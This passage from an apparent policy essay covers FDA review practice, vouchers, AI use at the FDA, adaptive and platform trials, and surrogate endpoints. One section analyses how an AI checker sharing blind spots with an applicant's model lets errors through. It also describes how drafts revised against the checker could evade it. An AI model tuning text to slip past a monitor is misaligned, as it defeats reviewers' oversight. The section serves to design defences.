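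Industry has more obvious influence over how the FDA spends its time. The FDA's *PDUFA VIII* lists more than 50 negotiating sessions with industry between November 2025 and early January 2026, and three with patient groups and other interested parties. Three trade associations represented the companies, according to RAPS's *PDUFA VIII FDA industry make significant progress toward agreement*. An agency that negotiates its goals this way will tend to promise what companies want, such as prompt answers and more meetings. Work that nobody in the negotiations asks for, such as monitoring drugs after approval, has to compete for the time that remains.

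The deadline studies don't show whether user fees make the FDA more lenient, because Congress introduced fees and deadlines together. A taxpayer-funded FDA with the same goal dates would presumably hurry in the same way. A better test would compare similar drugs from companies that pay the fees and companies that are exempt. If fees lead to leniency, the FDA should reject the exempt companies' drugs more often.

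### Selling and awarding places in the queue

A voucher lets a company have one of its drugs reviewed ahead of others. Congress created the first kind in 2007. A company that wins approval for a drug against a neglected tropical disease receives a voucher for a six-month priority review of a different drug, even one that would not qualify on its merits. Congress later added vouchers for rare childhood diseases and for countermeasures against threats such as bioterrorism.

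Companies can sell these vouchers. One sold for $67.5 million in 2014 and another for $350 million the following year. These prices are plausible because priority review saves four months, which is worth about $330 million for a drug that earns $1 billion a year in profit. The company that uses a voucher also pays an extra fee, which the FDA (2025) calculates from the additional cost of a priority review.

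The voucher scheme rewards research into diseases that offer little profit, without spending public money. But a priority review takes about as much work as a standard one and must be finished sooner, so another applicant has to wait unless the extra fee has already paid for more reviewers. The drug that moves ahead may also matter little to patients, since a voucher is worth most to the company with the largest expected sales.

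In June 2025 the FDA announced a voucher of its own, the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher. It promises a decision within one to two months of a complete application, and companies can't sell it. FDA officials choose the recipients, favoring products that address a public health crisis or an unmet need, or that bring manufacturing to the United States. In principle this is better than a sale, because officials can pick the drugs that patients need most. But where a drug is made is unrelated to how urgently patients need it, and companies will lobby for any advantage that officials hand out at their discretion. A one-month review also compresses the final stage of the work far more than the ordinary goals do, and Carpenter and colleagues think that stage is where deadlines cause harm.

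### AI tools inside the FDA

Vouchers only change the order of the queue, but AI might shorten it by letting the same staff do more. In June 2025 the FDA gave all its employees access to Elsa, a tool built on a large language model, which they could use to summarize reports of side effects, compare labels and write code. That December the agency announced plans for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, to support reviews, inspections and office work (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*). The FDA reported 148% more uses of AI in 2025 than in 2024.

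There is little public evidence of how much time AI saves reviewers. When the FDA announced the results of its first AI-assisted review pilot in May 2025, it quoted a reviewer as saying that tasks that used to take three days now took minutes. Even if that is right, those tasks are only part of a review. If summarizing and drafting took up a fifth of the 7,849 hours in an average new-drug review, and AI made that part ten times as fast, the whole review would take 18% less work. That would just make up for the 18% of staff the drug and biologics centers lost in fiscal 2025. If reviewers had to spend one hour checking the AI's output for every two hours saved, the gain would drop to 9%.

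Elsa's output needed checking. In July 2025 FDA employees told CNN that it had cited studies that did not exist and misrepresented real ones. Makary, the commissioner at the time, said he had not heard those concerns and that staff did not have to use the tool. Language models have improved a great deal since, so the error rate is probably lower now. An invented study is also fairly easy to catch, because a reviewer can look it up. But if a summary leaves out a side effect, the reviewer will notice only by reading the original report, which is the work Elsa was meant to save.

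It is unclear who now directs the effort. Makary, its main champion, has left, as have the FDA's chief AI officer and acting chief information officer. In July the acting commissioner, Diamantas, said AI was still a top priority, but Tala Fakhouri, a specialist in AI and drug regulation, told Bilodeau it was unclear who led agency-wide work and how it was governed. The agency has since changed acting commissioners again.

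### Evidence that companies produce with AI

Companies also use AI to produce some of the evidence they submit. In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance on how to show that such evidence is credible. The guidance covers AI used to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, but not AI used to discover drugs. This distinction is sensible because a trial tests a molecule the same way however the company found it.

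One of the FDA's examples is a drug that causes a life-threatening reaction in some patients. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in the hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants a model to predict who is at low risk and can go home. Under the guidance it would take seven steps:

1. State the question, which here is which participants can safely leave.
2. Define the context of use, meaning what the model will do and what other evidence will inform the decision.
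3. Assess the risk, by combining how much the decision depends on the model with how bad a wrong decision would be. If the model alone decides, and a mistake could kill someone, the risk is high.
4. Write a plan for showing that the model's output is credible, with more demanding tests for higher risks.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Record the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this use.

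If the model isn't credible enough for its intended use, the company can rely on it less, for example by adding a blood test to the decision. It can also collect more data, add safeguards or change the model. Under the framework, a model's credibility depends on how it is used, so the same model might be good enough to decide which patients a nurse should check first but not which patients can go home.

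In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency published ten joint principles for AI in drug development. They repeat the emphasis on a clear context of use and tests matched to the risk. They also call for human-centered design, adherence to standards, expertise from several fields, documented data, sound model development, monitoring throughout a system's life and plain information for users. The principles are broad, and companies still have to work out what evidence would satisfy them.

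AI agents make that harder. Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, compared existing rules and standards with what agents do and interviewed 18 specialists. They found that the rules and standards cover data quality, risk classification and monitoring well but set no minimum requirements for limiting an agent's autonomy, controlling which tools it may use or reconstructing the steps it took. Most of the researchers work for AstraZeneca, Nvidia or IQVIA, which stand to benefit from workable rules for agents, and they use their gap analysis to support their own framework.

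Burugupalli and colleagues' examples are still a good reason to check an agent's steps as well as its result. An agent that recommends hospitals for a trial might read the trial plan correctly and retrieve each hospital's past recruitment correctly, but fail to report that one hospital is now full. The final ranking would look reasonable. They also argue that a company should judge an agent's risk by what the agent could do if its controls failed, and should test human review of the output as a safeguard rather than assume it makes the risk low.

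### When the reviewer's model shares the applicant's errors

If a company uses AI to analyze its data and the FDA uses AI to check the analysis, the check is less useful if the two systems make the same mistakes. They may, because developers train many models on similar text with similar methods. The FDA's AI tool, Elsa, was built on Claude, according to press reports at its launch, and drug companies can use Claude too.

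Suppose an application makes 1,000 factual claims and 50 of them are wrong. A checker that misses 10% of errors at random would let 5 through. Now suppose the checker has the same blind spots as the company's model for 40% of the errors and misses 10% of the rest. It would let through all 20 of the shared errors and 3 of the other 30. In general, the share of errors that survive is

s + (1 − s) × m

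where s is the share of errors that the two models have in common and m is the checker's miss rate for the others.

| Who checks | Errors that remain, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| A model with independent errors, missing 10% | 5 |
| A model that shares 40% of the errors and misses 10% of the rest | 23 |
| The same model, run many times | At least 20 |
| A person with independent errors, missing 30% | 15 |
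| The shared-error model, then the person | 7 |

Although the person in the table is three times as likely as the model to miss an ordinary error, the person leaves fewer errors in total. Running the model again is fast and costs little, but it can remove only the 3 errors the model missed by chance. Among the options in the table that use the flawed model, adding a person who reads the original evidence leaves the fewest errors. If that person reads only the model's summary, the shared errors will probably remain.

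The 40% is invented for illustration, but researchers have found that models' errors overlap a good deal. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, chance would produce about 33%. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them, so buying the reviewer's model from another supplier may help less than hoped. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves.

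Applicants could make the overlap worse without intending to deceive. A company with access to the FDA's model, or a similar one, would naturally run its draft through it and revise until the model flagged no more problems. Some revisions would correct real faults, but others would only reword a passage so that the model no longer detected the fault. The FDA's model would then detect few of the faults that remained in the application.

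The FDA can reduce this problem by checking in ways that don't depend on a language model's judgment. Ordinary software can confirm that every cited study exists. Statisticians can recalculate the results from each patient's data, as they already do, and find errors in the analysis however convincingly the company has described it. The agency could also measure the overlap by planting errors in old applications and counting how many are missed by both its own model and the models companies commonly use.

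## Adaptive and platform trials

Trial patients are scarce, so designers look for ways to learn more from each one. An adaptive trial changes as its data come in, following rules its planners set in advance. For example, it may stop early or drop a dose that isn't working. A platform trial is an ongoing trial that tests several treatments against a shared control group and adds or drops treatments over time. Many platform trials are also adaptive.

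### Looking at the results early

In the earlier example of a 200-patient trial, if 30 patients on placebo recovered, at least 44 on the drug had to recover for the trial to succeed. The company could save time by checking the results after the first 100 patients and stopping the trial if the drug was clearly working.

Each extra check gives an inert drug another chance to pass by luck. If statisticians apply the usual 2.5% threshold halfway through and again at the end, an inert drug passes about 4% of the time. With five evenly spaced checks it passes about 7% of the time, and with ten, almost 10%. The gap between the treated and control groups fluctuates as results arrive, so an inert drug may be well ahead after 100 patients and level after 200. If the trial stops at 100, it records a success that the full trial would not have found.

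Statisticians deal with this by dividing the 2.5% among the checks. An error-spending rule sets how much of it a trial may have used by the time a given share of the data has been collected, and each check has its own threshold. The number and timing of the checks can change later, as long as the results don't influence the change.

One common rule permits very few false positives early on. With a single check halfway, it gives an inert drug a 0.15% chance of passing then and leaves the rest of the allowed false-positive chance for the end. If 15 of the first 50 placebo patients had recovered, at least 30 of the first 50 on the drug would have to recover for the trial to stop. At the end, the company would still need 44 recoveries on the drug against 30 on placebo, so the early check makes the final test almost no harder to pass.

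A trial of a drug that raises the recovery rate from 30% to 50% would stop halfway about one time in six. The trials that stop would report a benefit of roughly 30 percentage points or more, although the true benefit is 20, because only unusually lucky results pass such a strict threshold. Regulators and drug companies warn of this bias in an international draft guideline, *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (FDA, 2025), and add that stopping early may also leave doctors knowing less about a drug's safety.

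### Stopping for futility

Most candidates fail, so stopping hopeless trials early reduces total enrollment more than stopping successful ones early. Suppose a trial stops halfway if the drug group has no more recoveries than the placebo group. A trial of an inert drug would stop there about half the time, which cuts average enrollment from 200 to about 150. A trial of the drug that works would stop there only about 2% of the time, and most of those trials would have failed anyway. This futility check also uses none of the error budget, because it can't turn a failure into a success.

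Early checks reduce the number of patients enrolled only if outcomes arrive quickly. If the trial enrolls 200 people a year and recovery takes three months to measure, the first 100 results are complete after nine months. By then 150 people have joined, so stopping means 50 fewer people enroll. If the outcome takes a year, all 200 will have joined before anyone can decide. The E20 draft lists fast enrollment with a slow outcome as a setting where an adaptive design may not help.

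An independent committee normally reviews the early results and keeps them from the company and the doctors. If doctors knew that the drug was outperforming the placebo, some would stop enrolling patients, who might be given the placebo instead.

Trials can also change size. Planners have to guess how many patients will recover without treatment, and they can correct that guess by checking the overall recovery rate without separating the two groups. Enlarging the trial because of the benefit seen so far is riskier, and according to the FDA draft, it can more than double the type I error rate if statisticians analyze the data in the ordinary way.

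### Shifting patients toward the better treatment

Some adaptive trials change the odds of getting each treatment as results come in. If more people recover on one drug than on another, the trial assigns the better-performing drug more often to those who join later. Supporters argue that fewer participants then receive the worse treatment.

With only two treatments, a trial that puts three patients on the drug for every one on placebo needs a third more people to achieve the same power as an even split. Instead of 100 patients in each group, it needs 200 on the drug and 67 on placebo. That means 33 fewer people get the placebo, but the trial enrolls 67 more people and takes longer, so patients outside it wait longer for the answer. Chance results early in the trial can also shift the odds of assignment toward the worse treatment.

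Changes in medical care during a trial can cause a subtler bias. Suppose a useless drug looks good early, so the ratio of patients assigned to the drug or placebo moves from 1:1 in the first 100 patients to 3:1 in the next 100. Meanwhile, better nursing raises everyone's recovery rate from 30% to 50%. Overall, 42% of the drug group and about 37% of the placebo group recover, because a larger share of the drug group joined after care improved. Statisticians can remove the bias by comparing only patients who joined in the same period, but this makes the estimate less precise.

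A 1985 adaptive trial in Michigan tested a machine that takes over the work of the lungs in newborns with severe breathing failure. The odds of assignment shifted so far toward the machine that only one baby received ordinary care. That baby died, and the 11 who received the machine all survived. A control group of one was too little evidence to convince many doctors, and researchers went on to run further trials. A British trial published in 1996 supported the adaptive trial's result. It assigned 185 babies with equal odds, and 59% died with ordinary care compared with 32% on the machine.

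Shifting the odds of assignment toward the treatments that are doing better makes more sense when a trial compares many treatments and outcomes are known quickly. Even then, keeping the odds fixed and dropping the treatments that are doing worse at planned checks gives much of the benefit with fewer problems.

### Sharing a control group

When five companies each run an ordinary trial, they recruit five control groups, all receiving the same placebo or standard care. With *n* patients in each group, the five trials need 10*n* patients, while a single trial that tests all five therapies against one shared control group needs 6*n*.

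It can do better still by enlarging the control group, since every drug's result depends on it. Let *K* be the number of drugs, *m* the number of patients on each drug and *c* the number of controls. The uncertainty in one comparison, measured as a variance, is proportional to 1/*m* + 1/*c*. In an ordinary trial this is 2/*n*, so matching its precision requires

1/*m* + 1/*c* = 2/*n*

One more control patient reduces the uncertainty of every comparison by about 1/*c*². Putting one more patient on each drug reduces it by about 1/*m*² but takes *K* patients, or 1/(*Km*²) per patient. The total is smallest when the two gains are equal, which happens when *c* = √*K* × *m*. Substituting this into the first equation gives

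*m* = *n*(1 + 1/√*K*)/2 and *c* = *n*(1 + √*K*)/2

The total, *Km* + *c*, is therefore

*n*(1 + √*K*)²/2

| Drugs tested | Separate trials | Shared control, equal groups | Shared control, best size | Saving over separate trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4*n* | 3*n* | 2.9*n* | 27% |
| 5 | 10*n* | 6*n* | 5.2*n* | 48% |
| 10 | 20*n* | 11*n* | 8.7*n* | 57% |
| 20 | 40*n* | 21*n* | 15.0*n* | 63% |

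If *n* is 100, the five drugs need 524 patients instead of 1,000. About 31% of the 524 are controls, compared with half in ordinary trials, so patients may be more willing to join. The saving cannot exceed 75%, because each drug needs at least *n*/2 patients of its own, however large the control group is.

The FDA's *Master Protocols for Drug and Biological Product Development* (2026), a revised draft guidance that covers platform trials, recommends considering a larger shared control group. One reason is that a larger group is less likely to do unusually badly by chance, which would make every drug compared with it look better than it is.

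Factorial trials get more information from each patient by assigning treatments independently. A computer might assign a patient to drug A or no drug A, and then separately to drug B or no drug B, so the patient counts fully in both comparisons. This design is unsuitable if the drugs are dangerous together or if one changes how well the other works.

### I-SPY 2 and STAMPEDE

I-SPY 2, which began in the United States in 2010, screens drugs for women with high-risk early breast cancer. Patients take a drug along with standard chemotherapy before surgery, and doctors then check whether any invasive cancer remains. This result is available after about six months, while measuring survival would take years. In the original design, a computer assigned patients more often to drugs that were doing well against their type of tumor. A drug "graduated" when its predicted chance of success in a 300-patient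 phase 3 trial was at least 85%. Each drug could be tested in no more than about 120 patients.

One of the first treatments to graduate from I-SPY 2 combined two drugs, veliparib and carboplatin. Investigators gave the combination to 72 women and compared them with 44 controls. In triple-negative breast cancer, which lacks the three usual drug targets, they estimated that invasive cancer disappeared in 51% of women on the combination and 26% of controls. A phase 3 trial of 634 women then tested the two drugs' contributions. Cancer disappeared in 53% of women who received both drugs with chemotherapy, 58% of those who received carboplatin and chemotherapy, and 31% of those who received chemotherapy alone. I-SPY 2 had correctly identified an effective combination with very few patients, but it could not show that veliparib added nothing because it had no group that received carboplatin without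 veliparib.

STAMPEDE tested treatments for advanced prostate cancer, mostly in Britain. It opened in 2005 with five treatment groups and a control group twice the size of each, close to the best ratio of √5 (about 2.2). It measured survival but dropped treatments based on an earlier sign, whether the cancer had started to progress again. In 2011 it stopped enrolling men in the two groups taking the painkiller celecoxib because the drug was not delaying progression.

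STAMPEDE's first survival results came in 2015, about a decade after the trial opened. Adding the chemotherapy drug docetaxel to standard treatment raised median survival from 71 months to 81. The trial had added another drug, abiraterone, in 2011, using the hospitals, staff and procedures already in place, and enrolled 1,917 men for that comparison in a little over two years. In 2017 the investigators reported that 83% of men on abiraterone survived three years, compared with 76% of controls. By the time recruitment closed in 2023, almost 12,000 men had joined.

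### RECOVERY and dexamethasone

RECOVERY, a British trial of treatments for people in the hospital with COVID-19, was much faster. It enrolled its first patients on March 19, 2020, and was soon testing four treatments: dexamethasone, hydroxychloroquine, the antibiotic azithromycin and a combination of two HIV drugs. Patients were twice as likely to get usual care alone as to get any one of these, which is the best ratio for a trial with four treatments.

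Doctors disagreed about whether to treat COVID-19 with dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that reduces inflammation. Many guidelines advised against steroids, yet in some places half of patients received them. The RECOVERY trial settled the question in hospitals run by 176 National Health Service organizations (Horby, Lim and colleagues, 2021). Staff enrolled patients on a website and completed a single online follow-up form for each, recording mainly whether the patient had died within 28 days.

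The planners could not calculate a sample size at the start because too little was known about the disease. Later the steering committee, which had not seen the results by treatment, decided that about 2,000 patients on dexamethasone and 4,000 on usual care would be enough. The trial reached that number on June 8, and the investigators announced the result eight days later, according to *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective*.

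| Patients at the start | Died on dexamethasone | Died on usual care | Rate ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a ventilator | 29.3% | 41.4% | 0.64 (0.51 to 0.81) |
| On oxygen only | 23.3% | 26.2% | 0.82 (0.72 to 0.94) |
| Neither | 17.8% | 14.0% | 1.19 (0.92 to 1.55) |
| All 6,425 | 22.9% | 25.7% | 0.83 (0.75 to 0.93) |

By these figures, treating about eight ventilated patients would prevent one death. Patients who needed no oxygen did not benefit and may have been harmed. A small trial would have had little chance of detecting this difference between groups.

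The overall result looks stronger because of a change in the analysis. By chance, the dexamethasone patients were 1.1 years older on average, so the statisticians added an adjustment for age that was not in the first plan. With the adjustment, luck alone would produce a gap this large less than one time in 1,000, compared with about one time in 65 using the raw counts. The adjustment was sensible because older people are more likely to die from COVID-19, and the benefit for ventilated patients is clear with or without it. The survival benefit lasted at least six months, according to RECOVERY's *Development Safety Update Report (DSUR)* (2026).

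By 2026 the trial had enrolled over 48,000 patients, including those with other kinds of pneumonia. It had given clear results for fifteen COVID-19 treatments, five of which saved lives, according to a RECOVERY summary. Many patients took part in more than one COVID-19 comparison, so enrollment across those comparisons adds up to about 93,000. Negative results also helped doctors, who could stop giving hydroxychloroquine after a comparison of 4,716 patients showed that it did not reduce deaths.

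During a routine review, RECOVERY's data monitoring committee also found that higher doses of steroids increased deaths among patients who did not need help with breathing. The trial stopped enrolling such patients for that treatment in May 2022.

### What most COVID-19 trials learned

Few other trials of the period could have detected the effect of dexamethasone. *Baseline results of a living systematic review for COVID-19 clinical trial registrations* covers every trial registered by April 3, 2020. The median randomized trial planned for 134 patients per group. If 20% of untreated patients die, a trial needs 906 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a treatment that prevents a quarter of those deaths. With 134 per group, the chance is about 19%.

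Finished trials were no larger. *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* reports a median of 101 participants across 251 trials, 86% of which compared just two groups. RECOVERY's dexamethasone comparison enrolled about as many people as 64 trials of that size. Statisticians can pool small trials afterwards, but only if the trials used similar doses and measured the same outcomes.

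*How informative were early SARS-CoV-2 treatment and prevention trials?* found that only 29.9% of the trials it audited met its three criteria for being informative. More than half lacked a rigorous design. The most common fault was inadequate blinding, so patients or staff might know who was getting the treatment. RECOVERY wasn't blinded either, but this matters less when the outcome is death, because recording a death takes little judgment.

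Researchers also duplicated one another's work. By May 2021 they had registered more than 400 studies of hydroxychloroquine, although RECOVERY had finished recruiting for its comparison of the drug in June 2020. Many patients and doctors were willing to take part in research, but nobody had the authority to direct them to the same few trials. Britain came closest to that kind of coordination because one health service ran most of its hospitals.

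### Why RECOVERY is hard to repeat

A shared control group can't compensate for too few patients or too few deaths. RECOVERY enrolled 11,303 people with COVID-19 in under twelve weeks, but only 1,357 people with influenza in three years for its comparison of the drug baloxavir. About 4% of the influenza patients died. Detecting a treatment that prevents a quarter of those deaths would take about 10,600 patients, or about 24 years of enrollment at the same pace. The trial also measures how long patients stay in the hospital, which may give an answer sooner.

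Most of RECOVERY's treatments were existing drugs whose safety and dosing doctors already understood. New candidates need more careful monitoring, and the FDA says its guidance on master protocols may not suit drugs being tested in people for the first time.

Blinding is harder too. If one drug is a daily pill and another a monthly injection, a control patient who receives a dummy pill knows they aren't getting the injected drug. Trial staff can prevent this by giving each patient dummy versions of every drug they aren't receiving, but patients then have to take many more pills and injections.

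Investigators running a platform trial for years must also choose which controls to use. A drug added in year four could also be compared with controls from years one to three. These older controls can add precision but risk bias, because standard care may have improved since they joined. After STAMPEDE's docetaxel result, doctors could offer docetaxel to new control patients, who were then no longer comparable with the earlier ones. The FDA wants the main comparison to use only controls who joined while the drug was available and could have received it, as PharmTech (2026) reported. This restriction reduces the saving in the table above, which assumes that all the drugs run at the same time.

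Statisticians disagree about how strictly to judge a trial that tests many drugs. If five inert drugs each have a 2.5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 12%. Dividing the 2.5% among the five would keep that chance to 2.5% at most, but each comparison would need about 49% more patients. Sharing controls would then reduce the number of patients by 22% instead of 48%. The correction makes little sense when the drugs are unrelated and belong to different companies, because five separate trials would produce just as many false positives on average, and no one would ask those companies for stricter thresholds. A correction is fair when one company tests five doses of one drug and needs only one success.

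A shared trial also needs drugs for the same disease, patients who could take any of them, and an outcome measure that suits every drug. One company may want to measure pain after three months, while another expects its drug to slow joint damage over two years.

Companies also have commercial reasons to avoid shared trials. Everyone can see if a competitor's drug does better under the same conditions, and the organizers, not the company, decide when the trial starts and what it measures. A company that can afford to recruit patients on its own may prefer to do so and try to get to market first. RECOVERY avoided much of this problem because the University of Oxford ran it with money from the government and charities.

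A platform also takes longer to set up than a single trial, because everyone involved must agree on the design, the data and who is responsible for safety. Hospitals do much of the extra work. In August 2026 a group representing trial sites questioned how practical the FDA's revised draft would be for them, RAPS reported. The extra time and work are worthwhile if many drugs will follow, but a company with only one drug has little reason to take them on.

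### What regulators accept

The E20 draft came from the International Council for Harmonisation, through which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards. It accepts adaptive designs for pivotal trials if the company specifies the possible changes in advance, controls the error rate and keeps early results confidential. It also says companies should justify each adaptation and generally limit the number of adaptations.

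Drug companies broadly welcomed the draft but complained that it seems to require more justification for an adaptive trial than for an ordinary one, according to Eglovitch's *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (2026). The complaint has some merit, because a fixed trial can also enroll patients needlessly, for example by continuing long after the drug has clearly failed. Regulators could ask companies to justify choosing a fixed design as well. But complicated adaptations are hard to check, and a surge of candidates would leave reviewers less time to check them. Simple rules for stopping a trial early for futility avoid most of this difficulty, and the draft treats a carefully planned check of this kind as adding little uncertainty.

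Bayesian methods can also reduce the number of patients a trial needs, because they build on earlier evidence. The FDA's January 2026 draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics*, covers trials that borrow data from earlier studies or from another group of patients. The FDA expects Bayesian methods to be especially useful in trials for children and people with rare diseases, because few of these patients are available.

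Suppose a new trial borrows data from 100 placebo patients in an earlier trial, 30% of whom recovered, and statisticians give each a fifth of the weight of a new patient. The 100 then count as 20, so a new trial with 40 placebo patients would have the precision of one with 60. But if care has improved and 40% of today's placebo patients recover, the combined estimate is about 37%, which makes the drug look three percentage points better than it is. The fewer new placebo patients a trial has, the more its result depends on whether the old ones were similar to them.

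Bayesian methods could also help with a flood of weak candidates. If few drugs of a certain kind have worked in the past, statisticians can start from a low estimate for the next one, which will then need stronger results to pass. Companies would prefer a higher estimate, so regulators would have to make sure that nobody chose the estimate to suit the drug.

### How many more candidates trials could absorb

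If five drugs share a control group of the best size, a trial can test 1.9 times as many candidates with the same number of patients. Futility checks increase this further by freeing places early. If about three-quarters of the candidates are ineffective, as in the earlier illustration of phase 2, and half of those are dropped halfway through, places become free about a fifth sooner on average. Together, the two methods allow about 2.4 times as many candidates, provided that outcomes arrive quickly and new drugs are always ready to join.

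That would be enough for a moderate increase. If AI raised the phase 1 pass rate to 85%, for example, 1.8 times as many candidates would need phase 2 trials. It would not be enough for a tenfold increase, because sharing controls can at most quadruple the number of candidates tested, even with an unlimited number of drugs in one trial.

Platforms could help most with the crowded targets that Booth described, where many companies are developing similar drugs for the same patients. In the earlier example, 13 drugs for one target reached phase 3 and needed between 4,000 and 39,000 people in total. A single platform could test all 13 against a shared control group with about 1,600 to 16,000. But these companies also have the most to lose from a direct comparison, so they may join only if public funders, insurers or regulators give them a reason to.

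Even a perfectly efficient trial can't report results until its outcome has been measured. The five companies each need 200 patients with a disease for which 500 people a year are willing to join a trial. Recruiting separately, they fill their trials in two years, but a platform needs only 524 patients and fills in just under 13 months. With a platform, results arrive after about 16 months instead of 27 if the outcome takes three months to measure, and after about 49 months instead of 60 if it takes three years. More patients, hospitals or money would shorten recruitment further, but results for the three-year outcome would still take at least three years unless the trial measured something that changes sooner.

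## Surrogate endpoints and accelerated approval

A surrogate endpoint is an early measurement, such as tumor size or the amount of virus in the blood, used in place of measuring how patients feel, how well they function and how long they live.

Many measurements correlate with an outcome but are useless as surrogates. In people with pneumonia, a high fever often goes with a more serious infection. Acetaminophen lowers the fever without killing the bacteria, so researchers who measured only temperature in a trial would wrongly conclude that it treats pneumonia. An antibiotic lowers the fever by killing the bacteria. Temperature might therefore be a reasonable surrogate in a trial of antibiotics, but not in a trial of painkillers. Whether a change in the measurement predicts a change in the outcome depends on how the treatment works.

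### How statisticians test a surrogate

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a strict criterion. Once doctors know a patient's surrogate result, knowing which treatment the patient received should not improve their prediction of the outcome:

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

Suppose 20% of cancer patients whose tumors shrink die within two years, compared with 60% of the others. Tumors shrink in 20% of patients on standard care and 50% of those on a new drug. If these death rates apply in both groups, 52% of patients die on standard care and 40% on the drug. But if the drug's side effects kill an extra 12 in every 100 patients, whether or not their tumors shrink, 52% die in both groups. The drug would still succeed in a trial that measured only tumor shrinkage.

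The criterion is hard to apply. Researchers can check it properly only in a trial that has already found a clear effect on the outcome, and a company with such a trial no longer needs the surrogate. A small trial may also miss a remaining difference between treatments. Other statisticians suggested calculating the share of the treatment's effect that the surrogate explains. *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2000) reports a share of 134% for two ovarian cancer trials, with a confidence interval from 73% to 195%.

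They recommended comparing many trials instead:

1. For each trial, estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the outcome.
2. Plot each trial as one point, with the first effect on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis.
3. Fit a line through the points and calculate R², the share of the variation in the outcome effects that the line explains.

A trial-level R² of 1 means that a treatment's effect on the surrogate exactly predicts its effect on the outcome, and 0 means that it does not predict it at all. The results below come from *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022).

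| Disease and surrogate | Outcome | Trials (patients) | Trial-level R² (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operable breast cancer: no invasive cancer left at surgery | Survival without relapse or similar events | 12 (11,955) | 0.03 (0.00 to 0.25) |
| Early HER2-positive breast cancer: survival without relapse | Survival | 8 (21,480) | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00) |
| Advanced colorectal cancer: time before the cancer grows, earlier analysis | Survival | 10 (1,744) | 0.98 (0.88 to 1.00) |
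| The same, later analysis | Survival | 22 (16,762) | 0.46 (0.24 to 0.68) |

The first row covers the measure that I-SPY 2 uses to screen drugs, which is whether any invasive cancer is left at surgery. Women with none left later relapsed or died at less than half the rate of other women. Yet a drug's effect on this measure barely predicted its effect on relapse. One reason is that women with milder disease do better on both, whatever the treatment. Doctors may also give stronger treatment after surgery to women who still have cancer, which narrows the difference in relapse between a trial's treatment groups. The 12 trials also mixed different kinds of breast cancer and very different treatments, so the measure may work better for some drugs than the 0.03 suggests. The FDA accepts the measure for accelerated approval but wants evidence of long-term benefit before granting full approval.

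The square root of R² is a correlation, like the ρ that Scannell and Bosley used for laboratory tests. It is about 0.17 for the surrogate in the first row and about 0.92 for the one in the second.

The colorectal results show that a surrogate can become less predictive over time. The surrogate in those trials predicted survival very well when patients had few other treatments after their cancer grew. Once they could switch to other effective drugs, survival depended less on the treatment in the trial.

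### Viral load in HIV

HIV usually takes years to cause AIDS, so a trial that waited for illness or death would be long and large. Viral load, the amount of virus in the blood, falls within weeks on an effective drug, and doctors can measure it in every participant. Most trials that companies run to win approval now count a patient's treatment as successful if viral load is below 50 copies per milliliter, according to *Resistance Analyses of Integrase Strand Transfer Inhibitors within Phase 3 Clinical Trials*. In the first decade of HIV trials, the threshold was 400, the lowest level tests could then detect.

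Viral load is a good surrogate in HIV because the virus causes the disease and the drugs help patients by stopping it from multiplying. Viral load also predicts whether people infect their partners. In a trial of 1,763 couples with one infected partner, starting treatment early suppressed the virus and cut transmission by more than 90%.

HIV kills CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, and patients with low counts are more likely to fall ill. In the Concorde trial, patients who started the drug zidovudine immediately had higher CD4 counts than those who waited, but they lived no longer. *Surrogate end points and their role in clinical trial* (2009), a letter to a pharmacology journal, cites this trial as a reason to doubt CD4 count as a surrogate for a drug's benefit. The count is still useful for judging how sick a patient is.

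### CAST and the missed path

People who have had a heart attack often have extra heartbeats, and those with many are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors reasoned that an extra beat could set off ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping, so suppressing the extra beats should save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this idea with the drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine. The investigators first gave the drugs to 2,309 patients. They then randomly assigned the 75% whose extra beats had become less frequent to continue treatment or take a placebo, so the comparison included only patients who had responded on the surrogate.

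After an average of 10 months, the investigators stopped giving encainide and flecainide. Their *Preliminary report* (1989) gave these results:

| | Encainide or flecainide (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) | 2.5 (1.6 to 4.5) |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and nonfatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) | 3.6 (1.7 to 8.5) |

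In the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo, according to NEJM Journal Watch. That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The investigators kept testing moricizine but stopped that trial too, because the drug also increased deaths and cardiac arrests.

The extra beats lay on only one of the paths from the drugs to death:

- **Expected:** drug → fewer extra beats → fewer fatal rhythms → fewer deaths
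- **Missed:** drug → slower electrical signals in damaged heart muscle → more fatal rhythms → more deaths

The investigators could not establish why the drugs killed people. The usual explanation is that the drugs block the sodium channels that carry electrical signals through the heart, which is dangerous when part of the muscle is scarred or short of blood. Suppressing extra beats may also have done little to prevent deaths, since the beats could be mainly a sign of a damaged heart.

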